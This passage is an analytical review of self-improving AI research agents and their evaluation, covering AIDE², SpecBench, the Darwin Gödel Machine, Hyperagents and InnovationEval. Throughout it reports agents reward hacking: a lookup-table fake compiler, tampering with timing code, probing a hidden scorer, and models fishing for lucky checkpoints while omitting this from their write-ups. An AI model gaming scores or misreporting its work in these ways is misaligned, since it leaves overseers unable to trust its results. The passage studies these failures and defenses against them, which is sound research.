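The rate was 55% for AIDE₀, 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for AIDE-human. Out of 38, these percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. To compare two agents, let $\bar{p}$ be their combined rate. The standard error of the gap between them is then

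$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}{38}}$$

The rates for AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ differ by 0.24. Their combined rate is 33 out of 76, or 0.43, which gives a standard error of 0.11 for the difference.

| Comparison | Cases | Gap in standard errors | Chance of such a gap between equal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ | 21 and 12 | 2.1 | 4% |
| AIDE₀ and AIDE₄₇ | 21 and 15 | 1.4 | 17% |
| AIDE-human and AIDE₈₅ | 15 and 12 | 0.7 | 47% |

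The fall from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ is probably real, but the evidence is borderline. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, puts the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance at 6% instead of 4%. The 38 cases are also not fully independent, since the same kernel can appear with more than one training program. There is no good evidence that AIDE₈₅ cheats less than AIDE-human, because the difference is only three cases.

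It is also debatable how many of these cases are cheating. Suppose a kernel accounts for 10% of training time and an agent legitimately makes it twice as fast. Training then takes 95% as long, a speedup of only about 1.05. If the researchers measured the speed of the whole training program, this kernel would count as reward hacking even though it does exactly what it should. An agent that never sped up a kernel would also have a reward hacking rate of zero, so a lower rate is an improvement only if the agent still finds useful speedups.

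If the improvement is real, one plausible cause is the reminder in AIDE₈₅'s prompts that private data will determine the score. Srikanth and colleagues did not test which rewrite was responsible. Adding that sentence to AIDE₀'s prompts and repeating the kernel test would be an easy way to check.

### A compiler that doesn't compile

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), another study from Weco, shows more clearly how searching for a high score can lead to cheating. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The study measures reward hacking as the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes.

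In one task, the agent had to write a C compiler. During the search it wrote a real one, 7,900 lines long, that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the correct outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that just looked up the answers there. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

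The search method in that run was AIDE, the predecessor of the agents in AIDE². AIDE² grades its agents on private data because of this kind of failure. But an inner agent still has only the public score to guide it, and it chooses its own final program.

Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, an agent wrote separate pieces of code that each passed their own test but didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues include such cases in their measure of reward hacking. An unfinished program is a different problem from a fake one, but it is equally misleading to a user who only looks at the visible tests.

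The gap tends to grow with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation, and some large programs are easy to divide into independent parts.

The gap between visible and real success can grow with more search. In an earlier study of kernels, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, it grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. The kernel test of AIDE₀ and its successors stopped after 20 steps, so their rates could be higher in longer runs.

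Better visible tests helped only sometimes. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap for the database task fell from 35 points to 9. For the C compiler, the gap rose by 25 points, apparently because the agent could not satisfy all the tests at once.

Asking the agent to check itself was also unreliable. In the kernel study, the researchers had the agent review its own work for signs of cheating whenever its score improved. This lowered the hacking rate on kernels from 79% to 59% but raised it on contest problems from 44% to 65%.

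### Gaming in other automated research

According to besthub.dev, Recursive's system tried to cheat on benchmarks. The company had chosen those benchmarks partly because it could protect their scoring. Recursive says it checks results for reward hacks and chance variation before counting them as progress, so the published gains are only as reliable as those checks.

The record that Recursive set out to beat, on the benchmark based on Karpathy's autoresearch, also contained what Recursive calls minor reward hacks. The record solution came from a public project in which dozens of people ran hundreds of agents. Recursive removed the hacks and ran the solution on 10 seeds, which gave the loss of 0.9372 that it reports as the previous best. Removing them was sensible, but it meant that a competitor decided which parts of the record were legitimate.

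Stronger models don't necessarily cheat less. A post on the forum LessWrong, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. All the models tried to change what the timing code measured, and Fable was more persistent and inventive about it than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable's best measured improvement was 22%, but that figure includes the effect of its hacks. It also set a legitimate record.

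### Private scores

The most common defense is to hide the final score from the agent. This would have caught the fake compiler at once. AIDE², however, hides the score only from the inner agent. The outer-loop agent reads the private grades of all earlier agents before it writes the next one, so over enough steps it can fit the quirks of the selection tasks.

The code also has to enforce the separation. AIDE₈₅'s patch for the crashing scoring script was useful, but it shows that a rewritten agent could affect how the private scoring ran, and a patch that inflated scores might have used the same route.

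An agent can exploit a score even when it can't access the scoring code, as Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researchers did. Anthropic removed the correct labels from their machines and had the agents send predictions to a remote server, which returned only a score. The agents still found ways to cheat. Any score reveals something about the answers. For example, an agent could change one prediction at a time and see whether the score goes up.

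According to Anthropic, limiting how often agents could submit suppressed the cheating only when the limit was extremely tight, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks.

### Statistical acceptance tests

A loop can also require stronger evidence before it accepts a change. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formal proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a statistical test. The system first picks a promising candidate using any data. It then freezes the candidate, compares it with the current version on fresh samples, and accepts it only if a result that good would be very unlikely without a real improvement.

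"Very unlikely" has to become stricter as the run goes on. A loop that made 99 independent tests at the usual 5% level would accept about five useless changes by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore set a limit δ on the chance of making even one such mistake in the whole run, and divide it among the tests. One of their rules gives test number $k$ the threshold

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

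These thresholds add up to less than δ, however many tests there are, because the middle terms of the sum cancel. With δ = 5%, the threshold is 2.5% for the first test and about 0.05% for the tenth.

The researchers tested this in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, on a small numerical problem where they knew the true quality of every candidate. When the loop used a quick check of eight samples, it accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. With the stricter test, it never did. The stricter test also raised the final solutions' success rate on tasks from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it required 8.9 times as many evaluations.

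An ordinary 5% test at each step did as well as the stricter test in this experiment and used slightly fewer resources. On a second version of the problem, the quick check made no mistakes on its own, so the stricter test only used more resources. In other simulations, the stricter test also rejected more useful changes than the ordinary one. It is most valuable when lucky results are common and wrongly accepting a change does a lot of harm.

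Wu and colleagues also ran a short demonstration with an image classifier. The first change raised accuracy by 11.7 percentage points on the development data and by 11.9 points on the fresh samples, so the system accepted it. The second seemed to add 0.43 points, but on 25,000 fresh samples, there were 405 that only the old version got right and 401 that only the new version got right. The system rejected the change, which a loop that simply kept the higher score would have accepted.

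AIDE² could use this kind of test with much less than nine times the computation, because it would need to retest only the rewrites that seemed to beat the incumbent. The main run had seven. Grading the rewrite and the incumbent five more times in each case would take 70 gradings, or about six days at two hours each. If the chance error is 0.005 per grade, the standard error of the gap between the two agents' average grades would fall to about 0.003. An average gain of 0.011 would then be 3.5 standard errors, which is more than the roughly 3.1 required by the seventh and strictest test.

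That would nearly double the length of the run, but Weco would have a much better idea of which rewrites had helped. The extra grades would still come from the same selection tasks, so they would not show that an improvement carries over to other work.

No acceptance test can fix a flawed metric. The fake compiler would have passed easily, because it did do better on the visible tests. Wu and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the stated objective. It also assumes the system can't alter the test or the data behind it.

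### Evaluators that change along with the agents

If agents learn to exploit a fixed evaluator, one response is to keep improving the evaluator. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that develops AI reviewers alongside the agents whose work they judge. The search runs in stages, and one reviewer judges everything within a stage so that the scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the system develops new reviewers and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people had accepted or rejected. If a new reviewer does better on these examples than the current one, it replaces it at the end of the stage, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer.

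The fixed examples keep the agents and reviewers from drifting towards a standard that only they share. But each reviewer's accuracy is an estimate. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the truth, the reviewer that looks best could be up to $2\eta$ worse than the one it replaces. With errors of up to 3 percentage points, a replacement could lower accuracy by up to 6 points. Picking the best of many reviewers on the same examples also brings back the selection effect.

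On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the best agent from this system passed 82.1% of the held-out tests. An agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator passed 75.0%. The pass rates in the comparison are all consistent with 112 attempts each. The difference would then be eight passes, or about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be luck.

The system also reduced a bias toward AI-written papers. A reviewer from the search with a fixed evaluator accepted them at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time, slightly less often than the lenient reviewer. One risk of this method is that some of the AI papers may have deserved to be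 accepted.

With tougher reviewers, the system produced AI writers whose papers did better. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the papers from its best writer, compared with 21.8% for the writer from the other search. The reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 86% of the best writer's papers and another accepting 5%.

Results for mathematical proofs also depended on the choice of graders. The new system's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, ahead of a human-designed one at 4.07. One of the three AI graders had been developed alongside the new prover. Without that grader, the new prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08.

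## Does a better research agent also become better at improving agents?

A better research agent is sometimes also better at improving agents, but nobody has shown that the gains grow from one round to the next. When Weco let one of its discovered agents run the outer loop of AIDE², the agent did about as well as the human-developed one. The best positive evidence comes from Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can rewrite its own rewriting procedure. It learned to make much faster progress on an unfamiliar task, but in a longer test, a version that started from scratch did almost as well.

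### Repeated and compounding improvement

Suppose the first round of rewriting raises an agent's score by $g$ points, and each later round gains $q$ times as much as the one before. If $q$ is not exactly 1, the total gain after $n$ rounds is

$$g + gq + gq^2 + \dots + gq^{n-1} = g\,\frac{1-q^n}{1-q}$$

If $q$ is below 1, the total gain levels off at $g/(1-q)$. With a first gain of $g = 10$ points and $q = 0.8$, the total never exceeds 50 points. If $q$ is 1, the score rises by the same amount each round. If $q$ stays above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

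An agent keeps improving as long as each round's gain is positive, but the improvement compounds only if each gain is larger than the last ($q$ above 1). The two are hard to distinguish in a short run. If the first round gains 10 points, three rounds gain a total of 27 points at $q = 0.9$ and 33 at $q = 1.1$, a difference that ordinary noise could hide. After ten rounds, the totals are 65 and 159.

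The series tracks progress by round, so if a better agent also finishes each round sooner, progress per day can accelerate even when $q$ is 1. But if the score has a maximum of 100%, $q$ must eventually fall below 1, even if the agent keeps improving in ways the score can't measure.

The accepted rewrites of AIDE² count as repeated improvement, because the agent doing the rewriting never changed. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) describe a *swap test* for whether the improver has got better. Researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare the agents they produce. One swap test can show that the later improver is better, but showing that the gains compound requires a series of tests in which the advantage grows each time.

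Controlled tests of this are rare. Chen and colleagues read 114 studies of self-improving systems. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver and 23 of those made some relevant comparison, but only 4 used the same starting agent and equal budgets. A looser test compares a run in which the improver can change with one in which it can't. This shows whether changing the improver helps over a whole run. But after a few steps the two runs are editing different agents, so a better result could come from a better improver or from a better agent to edit.

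### The ignition test

Weco tested this on AIDE² by swapping the agent that did the rewriting. All six runs started from AIDE₄₇ and lasted 50 steps. AIDE₄₇ did the rewriting in three runs, and AIDE-human did it in the other three. Srikanth and colleagues call this the *ignition test* because they think the loop can accelerate only if the agents it discovers are better at rewriting agents than the agent that discovered them.

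The runs driven by AIDE₄₇ ended with an average grade of 0.780, and those driven by AIDE-human with 0.782. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent drove only three runs and the final grades varied between them. They also didn't test the resulting agents on held-out benchmarks, so the final grades partly reflect luck in selection.

A test this small could only have detected a large advantage. If final grades have a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 0.01 × √(2/3), or about 0.008, and would have to reach about 0.023 to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. The entire main run raised the grade by only 0.075. More runs would make smaller advantages detectable, but 50 steps take about four days at the main run's pace, so ten runs for each of the two agents would take about 80 days of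 running time, though several could run in parallel.

With AIDE₄₇ as the improver, the average grade approached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human. If the difference is real, AIDE₄₇ would need about half as much grading, which accounts for most of the cost. Speed might also be a better measure than the final grade. Both agents were improving the same starting agent on the same tasks with the same cheap model, so if there was a limit on the grade, a better improver would reach it sooner but wouldn't exceed it.

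But a grade rises only when the loop accepts a rewrite, which is rare. The main run is in effect a fourth run with AIDE-human as the improver, since it continued from AIDE₄₇ for another 52 steps. It accepted two rewrites, after 16 and 38 steps, and ended at 0.778. With so few acceptances, one lucky proposal can change a three-run average a lot, so the earlier rise is only a hint. Even if more runs confirmed it, reaching the same grade sooner would show that the improver is more efficient, not that its gains grow.

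*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends comparing improvers by how their held-out improvement changes with the number of evaluations, tokens and computing time used. If Weco had planned its test that way, speed would have been one of the main results rather than a pattern in the curves.

The test also included no runs driven by AIDE₀. AIDE₄₇ roughly matched an agent with two years of engineering behind it, so the outer loop may have produced a much better improver than AIDE₀. But AIDE₀ might have done just as well, which would suggest that the outer loop's results depend mostly on the language model and hardly at all on the harness. Weco also did not test AIDE₈₅, its best agent, as an improver.

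### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In AIDE², someone has to decide whether to promote a discovered agent to the outer loop. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids that decision because every agent rewrites itself. It starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. At each step, the system picks an agent, which reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature. The agent then adds the feature to its own code, as if this were an ordinary programming task. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

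The system picks parents at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children. An agent that solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ such children gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and already has nine working children has a weight of 0.05. One that solves only 20% but has no children has almost the same weight, so the system still sometimes builds on weak agents that may lead to better ones.

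After 80 steps, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, up from 20%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a successor that reached 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot, although it used a newer model.

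The agents gave themselves tools to view particular lines of a file and to replace a single passage instead of the whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. How an agent carried out an idea mattered a great deal. Li, Li and Li (2026) point out in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* that two agents added finer-grained editing, but one solved 23.3% of tasks and the other 40.5%.

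Zhang and colleagues also ran three restricted versions of the system. The Polyglot scores in this table are for a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent does all the rewriting | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The system always picks the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest agent rewrites itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

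The first two rows compare a changing improver with a fixed one. The gap between them on Polyglot is probably real. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the fixed version's scores vary as much, a gap this large between its single result of 28% and that average would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

More direct evidence also suggests that the improved agents were better at rewriting. In the full SWE-bench run, 41 of 80 new versions (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) when the original agent did all the rewriting. The gap is about 2.4 standard errors.

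But self-rewriting raised scores only when the system also kept weaker agents available as parents. When the system always picked the best agent so far to rewrite itself, scores were about the same as when the original agent did the rewriting. AIDE² always edits its best-graded agent, so it may be missing some of this benefit.

### Is a good programmer a good self-rewriter?

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting itself. This is plausible for adding a feature, which is a programming task. Deciding which feature to add takes a different skill, and the agent gets help with that from a fixed, human-written procedure that turns its logs into a proposal.

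The Polyglot run casts some doubt on the assumption that coding skill determines rewriting skill. The agents solved the exercises with OpenAI's o3-mini but rewrote themselves with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues later tested the first and best agents on the exercises with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first scored 32.0% and the best 33.3%. The best agent was therefore hardly a better programmer than the first when it used the model that did the rewriting. If the assumption were right, self-rewriting should have made little difference in this run, but the full system beat the version with a fixed improver by 10 points.

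The fixed-improver run may just have been unlucky, or the agents may have got better at something Polyglot doesn't measure well. Its exercises mostly involve writing a single file from scratch, while an agent that rewrites itself has to navigate a larger codebase, where precise editing tools are more useful. Either way, the Polyglot score was a poor guide to how well an agent could rewrite itself.

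*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption more broadly. It measured how well an agent's score, which earlier systems used to pick parents, predicted the success of its descendants. The correlations were only 0.27 to 0.44, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

Their own system judges an agent by its whole *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It estimates an agent's potential as the share of tests that the clade has passed so far:

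$$\frac{\text{tests passed by the clade}}{\text{tests passed by the clade} + \text{tests failed by the clade}}$$

Suppose agent A passed 12 of 20 tests and its two children passed 5 and 4 of 20. A's clade, meaning A and its children, passed 21 of 60, or 35%. Agent B passed only 8 of 20, but its children passed 11 and 14, so its clade passed 33 of 60, or 55%. A system that ranks agents by their own scores would favor A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine ranks them by their clades' results and would favor B.

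This estimate correlated with descendants' success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Some of the advantage is unsurprising, because the estimate already uses descendants' results. The definition of success also favors early agents because it depends on the best agent in the clade. Every ancestor of a run's best agent gets credit for it, including a weak first agent.

On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the best agent solved 34 (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) and 30 (50%) for two earlier methods. Chance could easily explain these differences. The saving in computation is more impressive, with 2.38 times fewer processor hours, but part of it may come from another feature of the system, which tests agents one task at a time and can drop bad ones early.

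The success of an agent's descendants is probably a better guide than the agent's own score for choosing what to rewrite next. But it doesn't isolate skill at rewriting. A child may do well because its parent edited well or simply because it inherited good code, and only a swap test can separate these two causes.

### Rewriting the procedure that rewrites

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving agents. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a *task agent*, which does the job, and a *meta agent*, which edits the whole program. The meta agent can therefore edit itself, including how it decides what to change. In the main experiments, people still set the scoring and the rule for choosing which hyperagents to modify next, and the hyperagents could not change either.

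The researchers ran the system on two tasks outside ordinary coding: predicting whether conferences had accepted machine-learning papers, and designing rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. During these runs, the meta agents built themselves a score tracker and a memory for lessons learned. In one entry, a meta agent noted that the most accurate paper reviewer so far was too harsh, and that a later version had overcorrected, accepting 94% of papers.

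Zhang and colleagues then tested whether these meta agents could help with a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 steps to produce a better task agent. The table shows the median improvement in test score across five runs, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Carried over from the earlier jobs | Improvement | 95% confidence interval |
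|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The first and third rows form a swap test, in which an old and a new meta agent start with the same task agent and have the same number of steps. The new meta agent did far better, and carrying over task skills explains little of the difference (second row). This is good evidence that a system can learn to be better at improving agents, and that the skill can carry over to a different kind of task.

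However, the starting score was zero because the original task agent didn't give its answers in the required format. The underlying model may have been able to grade mathematics reasonably well from the start. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from fixing the format, which the original meta agent usually failed to do in 50 steps. In another experiment, the researchers started with a working grader that people had designed. After 200 steps, its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, a much smaller gain.

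The advantage also nearly disappeared in a longer test. When the meta agents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 steps, the hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a small gain is meaningful at this level, because higher scores are harder to improve. That may be true, but the difference is not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

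As in the ignition test, there were signs of a faster start but no clear difference at the end. Both groups may have approached the limit of what the model could do on that task, or the inexperienced hyperagents may have had time to make the same improvements to themselves. Most engineers would have included a score tracker and a memory from the beginning, but Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the first version bare. An agent benefits from adding a memory only once, so this kind of gain is likely to shrink in later rounds.

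*Predict Before You Modify* (2026), a follow-up study, suggests that Hyperagents still misses some simple improvements. The study measured all the agents that Hyperagents produced in coding runs, not just the best ones. In the median run, the agents solved an average of 17% of ten preliminary tasks. That average rose to 29% when the researchers had Hyperagents revise each draft once, and to 36.5% when a predictive model also gave feedback. Hyperagents could in principle have added a revision step to its own code.

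### Could the gains compound later?

The case for compounding rests mainly on better models. All these systems kept their language models fixed, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did its rewriting with a model from 2024. Whether self-rewriting helps at all can depend on the model. In the STOP experiments, the improver got better over several rounds with GPT-4 and worse with GPT-3.5. So $q$ might be below 1 with one model and above 1 with a much stronger one. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that future agents could rewrite the scripts that train their own models, which would raise the limit on what a better harness can achieve. More and longer runs might also reveal effects that three or five short ones can't.

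Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, made the opposing case in his March 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*. He thinks an intelligence explosion requires a loop that runs without outside help, produces larger gains each time and doesn't lose efficiency. He agrees that models are already helping to build their successors, but expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

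One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, while building a leading model means balancing many goals at once. Another is that adding more agents brings diminishing returns, because similar models have similar ideas and someone has to direct them. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law in computing. If workers can share a fraction $p$ of a job and the rest has to happen in sequence, then $n$ workers speed it up by a factor of

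$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

If workers can share 90% of a job, 10 of them make it 5.3 times as fast and 100 make it 9.2 times as fast, but no number can make it more than 10 times as fast. Lambert adds that people will still decide which experiments get expensive computing time.

Lambert relies on analogies and professional experience rather than measurements, and he wrote before the much stronger models of summer 2026, which may have weakened his claims about what agents can't do. His argument about bottlenecks depends less on how good the models are, although a model that can direct other agents well would relieve one of those bottlenecks. He still expects progress, but he expects it to look more linear than exponential, which corresponds to a $q$ of about 1.

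Fixed evaluators are another reason to expect diminishing returns, because the easiest gains on a given set of tasks run out. Zhang and colleagues list fixed tasks and selection rules among the limitations of Hyperagents. Some newer systems develop the evaluator along with the agents. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* names the quality of feedback, interactions between updates and the need for independent validation as the main constraints on self-improvement. Another survey, which Chen and colleagues cite, finds limited evidence that improvements persist and compound.

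On current evidence, falling returns seem more likely for systems that rewrite only a harness. Both tests that gave a possibly better improver time to show an advantage ended in a statistical tie, and many known improvements to the improvers are standard features that a system can add only once. But both tests used scores with an upper limit, which could hide further progress, and neither let the system train a better model.

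## Do these results carry over to research without a clear score?

These results probably don't carry over yet. The outer loops described so far all improved agents at tasks with a score. When researchers gave agents open-ended questions, the agents handled the engineering well but did the research badly. Agents have also struggled with some research problems that did have a score, so the lack of one can't be the whole explanation.

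### What an outer loop needs from a score

An outer loop chooses between agents by their scores, so it needs scores that are easy to measure often and that nobody seriously disputes. AIDE² could try 99 rewrites in eight days because scripts did the scoring. If an expert had needed to read and judge every result, the loop might have tried two or three in that time.

Much of research, such as choosing the question, doesn't produce a clear score. *Research with AI Agents*, a 2026 article, argues that formal criteria can't fully capture how much a question matters to a field or to society. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had a coding agent pick its own questions. All five final runs produced complete papers, which AI reviewers judged to be at or near the level of a conference workshop. But during development, the papers' topics shifted a lot when Fujimura reworded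 the one- or two-sentence description of the research area, so the person writing that description still had a good deal of influence over the choice of question.

Somebody also has to design a test that would convince a skeptic. Suppose an agent invents a way to detect that a model's input data has changed, and shows that it works on three datasets the agent made up. The detection rate is a number, but nobody can learn from it whether real data changes in the same way. The agent could also raise the rate by making up easier datasets.

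The ability to spot wrong results is even harder to score, because nobody can count the errors that everyone has missed. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes audit agents that help find errors by tracing each claim back to saved records and repeating the analysis. Scientists working with these agents found 14 times as many real errors as scientists who checked by hand, but the comparison doesn't show how many errors remained.

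Mathematical proof is at the other extreme, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Mathematicians also agreed long ago that the famous conjectures were worth settling. AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of famous conjectures in 2026, which shows what they can do when a computer can verify the answer.

Even a perfect proof checker would not be enough for an outer loop, because it only marks each proof pass or fail. On a famous conjecture, almost every version of an agent would fail, and the results wouldn't show which rewrite had come closest. The loop would need a range of easier problems to grade its agents on.

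### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without a score. In what they call a *shadow evaluation*, they chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. An agent received each paper's central question and had to write its own paper answering it. The original authors then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

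The agents could not have memorized the answers or found them online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review is noisier. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data given to TabPFN, a type of model that works on tables, no longer resembles its usual data. The report calls this project TabPFN, after the model.

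Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. Each had five days, $3,000 for model calls and separate credits for GPUs. They could use the web, start helper agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers. People intervened to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by one day and ask for a more readable final draft.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
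| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject". The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

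Things went wrong when those hypotheses failed. From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes:

- **Poor judgment about what a good paper needs.** The agents relied on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets, and presented weak negative results as findings.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When a reviewer criticized the design of an experiment, the agents usually narrowed their claims or added caveats instead of designing a better one.
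- **Too little backtracking.** The TabPFN agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time arguing that no such detector could work.
- **Poor awareness of resources.** Both agents used less than half of their budget for model calls, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline.
- **Instruction drift.** The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers broke the page limit.

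The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points that the human experts later made. But it mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. One outside reviewing tool was much more lenient than the others, and both agents cited its approval in their final reports.

To check whether the harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. Unlike the earlier agent, this one spent its money too quickly. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset, but its paper still made no new contribution.

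Two papers are a very small sample. Agents that could answer half of all such questions well would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The low grades are more informative than the number of failures, since neither paper came close to acceptance. But the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They have published the reviews, and the logs for the paper that has since become public, so others can check their interpretation.

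The choice of model also limits the conclusion. Fable 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in Prime Intellect's speedrun test, but Kirgis and colleagues did not use it because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

After some pilot runs, Fable 5 was given the logs and told to edit the harness so that the same failures would not happen again. This amounts to one step of an outer loop, applied to open-ended research. Fable 5 put too much weight on single examples and changed rules throughout the harness, and none of its changes seemed to address the main problems.

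AIDE² also produced many bad rewrites, but it could grade them and discard them. Here, grading one rewrite on one question would take a six-day run and an expert's review. At $3,000 each in model calls, 99 grades would cost about $300,000 and take more than a year and a half if done one after another.

### Rediscovering a method

When research has no clear score, researchers can create one by asking an agent to match a discovery that people have already made. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test, InnovationEval, from the research organization Epoch AI. Owen's full report gives an early answer of "No" to its title question.

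The agents had to invent a new *post-training* method, a way to train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

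Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower and seems to have copied earlier methods that Sol had access to. The legitimate part of the method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement when results were compared after similar training times. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances at a lucky score. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol omitted them from its own. The same selection effect can inflate the grades in an outer loop, but here the agents caused it themselves.

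Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their two main runs, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason for the difference from InnovationEval is that InnovationEval gave its agents a clear score to raise. Such a score makes progress easier to measure, but agents can also game it.

The models had difficulty implementing the idea as well as coming up with it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original when given the paper's text.

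InnovationEval has so far used a single discovery, and agents might do better or worse on another. If Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 applied in this test, they may also have lowered its score. But they can't explain the results for the OpenAI models.

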